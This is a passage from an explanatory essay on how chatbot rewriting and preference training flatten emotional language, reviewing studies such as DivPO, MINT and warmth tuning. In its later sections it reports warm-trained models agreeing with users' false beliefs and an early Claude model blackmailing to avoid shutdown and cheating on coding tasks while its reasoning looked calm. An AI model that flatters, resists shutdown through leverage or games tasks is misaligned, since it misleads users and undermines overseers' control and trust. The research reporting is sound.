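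Clinicians look for similar information in patients' wording. In *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents* (Albayrak, Aslan Genç and colleagues, 2026), 445 patients at three Turkish psychiatric clinics completed 24 sentences with openings such as "My mother…". Patients who used more negative-emotion words tended to have more severe symptoms (correlations of 0.25 to 0.35). Anger words correlated more strongly with conduct problems than sadness words did. If a chatbot replaced both kinds of word with "upset", this difference would be lost.

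These patients wrote by hand under supervision, so chatbots could not have affected their wording. The risk is greater for studies that use emails, posts or online forms. Such measures can be unreliable even without chatbots. *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* found that signs of depression in one writing task may not carry over to another. Albayrak and colleagues recommend their measure for research, but not as a standalone diagnostic tool.

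Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, measured directly what polishing hides. They took messages that people had already rated for qualities such as toxicity and distress, and asked four chatbots to "polish this message before I send it". Other models, trained on human text, then tried to recover the original ratings. The table shows how much of their accuracy survived with the chatbot that rewrote most heavily and the one that rewrote least:

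| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 42% | 94% |
| Politeness | 67% | 97% |
| Distress | 86% | 101% |
| Emotion intensity | 93% | 98% |

When Llama polished messages, it removed profanity from 82% of those that contained it and repeated punctuation from 84% of those that contained that. It changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". In a simulation where half the senders polished their messages with Llama, a program meant to identify the most hostile tenth of senders found 73% of those who wrote unaided and 6% of those who polished. Retraining the program on polished text recovered only 39% of the lost accuracy on toxicity, because messages that had differed greatly in hostility were now worded almost identically.

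Distress was better preserved, but Llama made calm messages sound much more distressed and distressed ones only slightly more so, which narrowed the gap between them by about a third of a standard deviation. A service that sorted such messages by urgency would get more false alarms. However, these messages were reactions to news stories, not requests for help.

All the readers were models, and people might notice hostility that a program misses. The test also can't show whether the range of feelings narrowed, because it scores one quality at a time.

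Opinion researchers face a similar loss. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* reports that 34% of participants recruited through an online platform had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. In simulations, the models' answers were more alike and more positive than human ones, especially about social groups. Janet Xu, one of the researchers, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that human answers usually contain "some amount of snark". If resentful people submit polite answers, a survey will underestimate how much groups dislike each other.

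### Suggested replies and suspected ones

AI wording can improve how people in a conversation see each other, as long as they don't suspect its use. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy issue in a messaging app, and randomly chose who could use Google's "smart replies", short ready-made answers. People with access sent 10.2% more messages per minute. The more smart replies someone used, the more cooperative their partner found them and the closer the partner felt to them.

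By contrast, people gave lower ratings to partners they suspected of using smart replies, whether or not the partners were using them. Their guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22). This part of the study wasn't randomized, so the poor impression could have caused the suspicion. Someone with a cold partner might decide afterwards that the replies had been automatic.

The researchers then gave another 291 pairs either positive suggestions, negative ones, Google's own or none. Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative in tone than those with positive ones or Google's. Nearly all of that difference came from the suggested messages themselves. But in the first experiment, people whose partners used smart replies also wrote more positively in their own words, so it is unclear whether the tone of suggestions spreads to what people write themselves. Both experiments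 used seven-minute chats about policy, so they can't show how smart replies affect friendships.

Studies of more personal messages mostly find that people react worse when they know the sender used AI. Chen and Chen cite research in which people who learned that a friend had used AI to help write to them thought the friend had made less effort and were less satisfied with the friendship. *Human 2.0?*, a review, concludes that people object more to the outsourcing of effort than to the AI itself. People rarely suspect AI use unless they are warned about it. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), readers who weren't told about possible AI use judged senders almost exactly as they judged people known to have written unaided.

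### What a kind message is worth

In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), participants judged an apology or an accusation, with or without an AI label. The label made the message less informative about the sender's character.

Suppose half the people who hurt you are sorry. Those who are sorry write a thoughtful apology 80% of the time, and those who aren't do so 20% of the time. A thoughtful apology then raises the chance that the person is sorry from 50% to 80%. If, with help from chatbots, those who aren't sorry write one 70% of the time, the same apology raises the chance only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%.

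This would happen even if every apology used different words, because the damage comes from the low effort involved rather than from narrow vocabulary. Uniform wording could add to the damage by making people suspicious. According to *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), most people can't reliably recognize AI text and rely on false clues such as wordiness. If chatbots' usual phrases of empathy became another clue, people who naturally console others that way would be suspected of using AI.

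People may also come to expect more of their friends' messages. Raters found chatbots' replies more empathic than those of hired writers, so someone used to such replies might find a friend's "ugh, that's rubbish, pub?" inadequate. In Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Zhivar Sourati says that people who don't use chatbots may still feel pressure to write like those around them. Alternatively, people may stop looking for care in the wording and look for it in a phone call or a shared memory. No study here followed friends or couples for long enough to show whether either happens.

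Some of the distrust may fade as AI help becomes normal. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) describes an experiment with Airbnb host profiles. People trusted profiles labelled as AI-written less when they were mixed with human-written ones. When every profile had the AI label, people trusted them about as much as they trusted an all-human set. This result may not apply to personal messages, because people may expect more sincerity from a sister than from a host.

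### When shared wording does no harm

For some people, a chatbot's standard phrases would be an improvement. People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying and describing their feelings, and Nook and colleagues cite research linking it to worse mental health and poorer results from therapy. Someone who always says "fine" might benefit from a chatbot that asks whether "lonely" or "resentful" is closer. That person's range would grow even if chatbot users as a group sounded more alike. The skill seems teachable, since *From Knowledge to Differentiation* reports that teaching people about emotions improved their ability to differentiate them. It is less clear whether people learn anything from a chatbot that writes the message for them.

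Most recipients would gladly do without the hostility that Chen and Chen count as a lost signal. A moderator needs to know who is abusive, but the target of the abuse may prefer the polished version. The original ratings also describe the draft, and a writer who asks for polish may have decided to be kinder. The harm comes when the anger was justified and the recipient never learns that they should apologize.

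For centuries, people have used other people's words to express their feelings. In 1741 the novelist Samuel Richardson published a manual of model letters for occasions such as courtship and bereavement, and printed greeting cards have been common since the nineteenth century. Few people mind that "With deepest sympathy" is unoriginal. A familiar phrase keeps the sender from saying something clumsy, and the bereaved person doesn't have to work out what it means.

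Chatbots differ from cards in ways that weaken this comparison. People know that a card's verse came from a shop, so they don't take it for the sender's own work. Cards are also for set occasions, and they don't affect how someone tells a partner about a bad day. A card leaves space for a line in the sender's own words, while a chatbot asked to polish the whole message may rewrite that line too.

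## Ways to widen the range, and reasons for restraint

Developers can train models to give more varied answers with little loss of quality. But none of the methods described here is designed for emotional vocabulary, and one study found that the emotional arcs of stories still became less varied after training meant to preserve variety. Developers also have good reasons to keep a chatbot's own tone restrained, though those reasons apply much less to the text it writes for other people.

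### Choosing the rarer of the good answers

Ordinary DPO often trains a model toward the highest-scoring response in a pool and away from the lowest. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept the training formula and changed only the choice of pairs. Their method, DivPO, builds each pair in four steps:

1. The model writes a pool of responses to one prompt.
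2. A reward model scores them.
3. The program sets aside a good group, with scores close to the best, and a bad group, with scores close to the worst.
4. It picks the most unusual response from the good group as the preferred one, and the most usual response from the bad group as the rejected one.

Suppose three replies to a disappointed football fan score 90 ("sad"), 86 ("gutted") and 84 ("crestfallen"), and the worst reply scores 10. Ordinary DPO would select "sad" as the preferred reply. If the good group covers the top tenth of the score range, the cutoff is 82 and all three replies qualify. DivPO then selects "crestfallen" because the model writes it least often.

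In the first test, each model invented a person 10,000 times. The table shows how many of the valid answers were different, as a percentage:

| | First names | Cities | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after DPO | 11.6 | 3.2 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after DivPO | 52.0 | 45.4 | 65.0 |

The 45.6% gain over DPO reported in the paper's abstract is actually 45.6 percentage points. The average rose from 8.5% to 54.1%, more than sixfold.

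The abstract also reports a 74.6% increase in "story diversity", but that figure comes from lists of five keywords for a story. When the original Llama model wrote full paragraphs from the keywords, those based on DivPO's keywords had only 15% more different words than those based on DPO's.

For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and 16 from the DivPO model contained 58. The effective number of words, calculated from the published counts, is about 22 for DPO and 50 for DivPO. The DPO model wrote "witness" 11 times and used no word that names a feeling, while the DivPO model's words included "wistful" and "ennui". This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single title that the researchers chose as an illustration.

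### Learning more from unusual stories

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, kept all the pairs but gave some more influence than others:

> loss for a pair = δ × ordinary DPO loss

Here δ measures how far the preferred story is, on average, from the other stories written for the same prompt. The researchers scaled it so the most typical story gets 0 and the average is 1. A pair in which the most typical story is preferred therefore has no effect on training.

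They used over 420,000 stories from a Reddit forum where many people answer the same prompt, and treated upvotes as a sign of quality. Their best model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, was about as varied in meaning as the human stories and slightly less varied in style. Its quality score was close to GPT-4o's.

One prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." All four of GPT-4o's stories were about self-doubt or fear of failure, and in three of them a loving partner offered support. The trained model wrote about a president who can't take a life, a couple with dark secrets sheltering from a storm, a child whose family hunts sea spirits, and a bear prince facing an arranged marriage. Such different plots probably involve different feelings too.

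Five of the paper's authors compared sets of stories without knowing which model had written them. They judged the trained model more varied than GPT-4o every time, and more varied than ordinary DPO by 62% to 26%. But their agreement on the DPO comparison was poor (0.12, where 1 is perfect), and they read only summaries, so they couldn't judge the wording.

A model trained with ordinary DPO on the same stories also produced more variety than GPT-4o, even when the researchers told GPT-4o to make each story very different from its previous ones. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning from thousands of writers, and less from the weighting. A developer who wants a wider emotional vocabulary might do best to collect more varied examples first.

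### Whether the gains reach emotion

Neither study measured emotional language. Li and colleagues object that both methods encourage difference without specifying which qualities of a story are worth preserving. A model could satisfy either method by changing names and settings while still moving every story from worry to hope.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the emotional arcs and types of opening in models' creative writing became less varied even with training methods designed to preserve diversity. Its preliminary explanation is that training amplifies preferences hidden in the reward.

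Newer methods still involve trade-offs between diversity and quality. In a comparison in *Creative Priming* (2026), one method raised a diversity score from 12.3 to 26 but lowered quality from 90.5 to 87.5. Another had the highest quality, 93.6, but slightly less diversity than the starting model.

In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) add a base model's responses to the candidate pool. These responses might supply the strong wording that Kim and Khalid found missing from their own pool, but the tuned model rewrites them first and could remove some of that wording.

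*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* proposes intervening earlier, by pretraining the model on documents paired with descriptions of their content and then preserving the variety of those descriptions during later training. If the descriptions included mood, the method might also preserve a variety of moods.

DivPO accepts any measure of diversity, so a developer could also use it to favour rare emotional words directly. None of these studies tested that.

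### Training a chatbot to vary its support

Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, trained models to vary how they support someone over a conversation. They used the ten empathy tactics from the study of templatic replies, such as validation, advice and questioning, and measured repetition as "stickiness":

> stickiness = the probability that a tactic appears in a reply if it appeared in the previous one

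GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 scored between 0.50 and 0.56 in 322 real conversations, while human supporters scored 0.27 in a separate set of 50. A standard measure of similarity in meaning barely distinguished the models from the human supporters.

Part of the gap must come from how many tactics each reply contains. If every reply used two of the ten tactics at random, stickiness (the chance that a tactic recurs in the next reply) would be 0.2, and with five tactics it would be 0.5. The human supporters averaged about two tactics and 21 words per reply, while the chatbots gave advice in 64–89% of their replies and information in 63–80%. The researchers also checked how often a tactic appeared when the previous reply had lacked it. This rate was close to the stickiness for people but far from it for chatbots, so chance doesn't explain the whole gap.

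Their training method, MINT, has the model write eight candidate replies at each point in a conversation. A reward model trained on counselling preferences scores their quality. A second score measures how much each reply departs from the previous one:

> novelty = Σ q ln(q/p)

For each tactic, q is its share of the new reply and p is its share of the previous reply, with a small constant added so that no share is zero. Suppose the previous reply had two sentences of validation and two of advice. Repeating that mix scores 0, replacing the advice with two questions scores about 1.2, and replacing both tactics with new ones scores about 2.4. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the candidates with the best combined scores.

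The researchers tested two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Another model rated the replies for empathy from 1 to 5:

| | Empathy, 1.7B | Stickiness, 1.7B | Empathy, 4B | Stickiness, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for empathy | 3.60 | 0.51 | 3.75 | 0.57 |
| Prompt that lists the tactics and those already used | 3.89 | 0.40 | 3.78 | 0.40 |
| Training for quality alone | 4.42 | 0.65 | 4.62 | 0.67 |
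| Training for quality and varied tokens | 4.38 | 0.63 | 4.58 | 0.57 |
| Training for quality and new tactics (MINT) | 4.54 | 0.51 | 4.67 | 0.42 |
| Training for quality and many tactics per reply | 3.56 | 0.86 | 3.49 | 0.86 |

MINT raised empathy by about 25% on both models but reduced stickiness only on the larger one. Training for quality alone raised empathy nearly as much, so most of the gain came from the quality score. But training for quality alone also made the models more repetitive, which adding the novelty score prevented. A prompt listing the tactics already used produced less repetition than MINT on both models, contrary to the abstract's claim that MINT beat every alternative on both measures.

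In the last row, rewarding variety within each reply made the conversation more repetitive than before, because the models learned to put nearly nine tactics into every reply.

The test has weaknesses. The AI judge gave the human supporters only 2.90 for empathy, perhaps because they wrote briefly. The models also responded to fixed transcripts containing a human supporter's earlier replies, so the results don't show whether the models would keep varying their approach in a live conversation.

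It is also unclear how much users mind the repetition. In 69 conversations, people tended to be less willing to use a chatbot again if it repeated the same tactics more (a correlation of −0.29). This was the only significant result in eight tests, and if the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in eight. MINT doesn't reward varied wording, so a model could switch from validation to questions and still call every feeling "overwhelming".

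### What a user can do with a prompt

Sahler and Jentzsch (2025), in *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*, compared instructions, personas and examples as ways to get a particular emotion from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without any emotional instruction, the model answered 55 of 80 questions neutrally and 23 joyfully. The researchers then asked for each of six emotions in turn, and scored how well a classifier's labels matched the requests, with 1 as a perfect match:

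| What the prompt contained | Score |
|---|---|
| An instruction, such as "expressing disgust" | 0.738 |
| The instruction and a persona called Paul | 0.739 |
| Six examples written by a person | 0.785 |
| Six examples written by another model | 0.605 |
| Six examples from an unrelated set of dialogues | 0.533 |

Most personas lowered the score. Good examples raised it, but a set written by a different human author scored only 0.645, below the plain instruction. The researchers chose the best prompt by testing many versions on the same questions, so its lead is probably somewhat inflated.

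A reply can be labeled with the requested emotion and still not be useful. When asked for the chemical formula of table salt in a sad tone, the model wrote only that it felt sad about not knowing the answer. The best prompt also produced no more varied wording than the default (a distinct-2 score of 0.969 against 0.974), so a user can evidently change the emotion without widening the vocabulary.

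Examples influence more than the emotion, since the model also copied hashtags and emoji when the examples contained them. Someone who wants help with a letter might therefore get closer to their own emotional vocabulary by pasting in a few old letters than by asking for "more feeling". However, the experiment used an old model, and nobody tested this with users' own writing.

Prompting can't recover all the variety lost in post-training. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* tested instructing tuned models to brainstorm ideas before writing a story, or to write several stories and vary them. The stories were still much less varied in meaning than those of the base models.

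### Varied for one user, uniform for millions

Someone who asks GPT-4o for one imaginary person can't tell that 10,000 requests would produce only 38 occupations. Replies can also vary within each conversation but repeat across users, which MINT would miss because it compares a reply only with the previous one in the same conversation. If a model learned to validate first, then ask a question, then give advice, each user would see three different replies, but a million users could see the same sequence.

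DivPO and Chung and colleagues' method come closer to solving this, because they compare many answers to the same prompt. But neither compares answers to different prompts, and people rarely describe a bad week in identical words. A popular prompt that asks for vivid emotional language could have the same problem if everyone who copies it gets the same vivid words. Examples from a user's own letters are more promising, because every user's letters are different.

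As with the template for empathy, ratings of individual replies can't reward this kind of variety. A developer would have to measure emotional vocabulary across all conversations, or have the chatbot choose at random among equally good registers.

### Flattery, hostility and dependence

The best evidence for restraint comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They took real conversations with chatbots, had a model rewrite the chatbots' responses to be warmer, and trained five models on the results. They told the rewriting model to use "caring, personal language", reassure users and validate their feelings, but keep every factual detail the same. These instructions appear in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

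The researchers then tested the models on medical questions, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The warm models made more errors than the originals, especially with users who were sad or mistaken:

| What the user's message included | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |

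In one example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the error, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. The abstract reports an increase in errors of 10 to 30 points, well above the average of 7.4 in the main test.

Further training alone doesn't explain the errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on "cold" rewrites, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral, the results ranged from a 3-point rise in errors to a 13-point drop. Warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length barely reduced the effect.

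The experiment is a good reason to limit reassurance and validation, but a weaker reason to limit emotional vocabulary, because a chatbot can vary its emotional words without being warmer. For example, "You sound humiliated, but the Earth is round" uses a precise emotional word and still corrects the error. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing flattery can make models more creative.

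Hostility is a simpler case, since few people want a chatbot that insults them. Calm may also affect what a model does. Sofroniew and colleagues put an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in fictional scenarios where it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, and it did so 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" vector in its activations raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it.

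But calm wording does not guarantee calm behaviour. When the researchers strengthened "desperate" during programming tasks, the model cheated more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm. They warn that training a model to suppress emotional expression might only teach it to hide the underlying state. A developer who removed every anxious word could lose a useful warning sign.

The argument about dependence has the least evidence. Sahler and Jentzsch warn that making AI more human-like may increase users' dependence on it, but they didn't test this. Zhan and colleagues cite research in which AI companions reduced loneliness. Both could be true if a companion relieves someone's loneliness at first but later makes it easier for them not to call a friend.

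### The tone developers aim for

The stated aims of OpenAI and Anthropic combine warmth with restraint. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and Anthropic wants its models to maintain a "warm relationship" with users. According to Anthropic's summary of their work, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest choosing pretraining data that shows "composed empathy" and "warmth while maintaining appropriate boundaries". They also prefer models that show emotion to models that learn to hide it.

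These aims can conflict. People may return more often to an engaging chatbot, and they would also do so if they had become dependent on it. The aims also describe the assistant's own manner, so they give little guidance on how angry a letter should sound when a user asks for an angry one.

### Speaking for itself and writing for someone else

Suppose a user's brother missed their mother's funeral. A chatbot could use the word "livid" in three ways:

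- "I'm livid with him too."
- "It sounds as if you're livid."
- "I'm livid that you weren't there", in a message for the user to send.

Only the first expresses a feeling of the chatbot's own, and it is the most likely to flatter the user or encourage dependence. The other two name the user's feeling, and replacing "livid" with "upset" would make them less accurate. A restrained chatbot therefore still needs a wide emotional vocabulary. Messages it writes for others need limits because they can threaten or abuse someone, but a developer can forbid threats without forbidding strong words.

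Models appear able to keep these roles apart to some extent. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors mostly reflect the emotions relevant to the text at hand. While Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions, and they may return to Claude's own at the end. The chatbots that played medical patients also expressed more fear and sadness than human actors did.

Training can still affect both roles at once. The finished Olmo model toned down fiction, although nobody had asked it to speak as an assistant. Li and colleagues found that its continuations of stories from three very different collections varied over 90% less in style than the human originals. Gemma's training toward calm used only number puzzles, but it also changed the model's replies to other kinds of question.

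Some new methods try to combine a base model's variety with a tuned model's ability to follow instructions. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) trains a single model to switch between the two. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) gives a base model more pretraining on creative writing, then restores its ability to follow instructions by adding an adjustable amount of the difference in weights between the tuned model and the base model. Both methods target creativity in general, so it is unknown whether they would let a chatbot write a furious letter while staying composed in its own voice.

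Preference tuning could also teach a chatbot to stay calm when it speaks for itself but write a furious letter when a user asks for one. A reward model scores a response together with the request, so it could learn this distinction if raters preferred the calm reply in the first case and the furious one in the second. A developer could then count the effective number of emotional words separately in each role, before and after training, to check that restraint in the chatbot's own voice had not narrowed the vocabulary it uses when writing for users.
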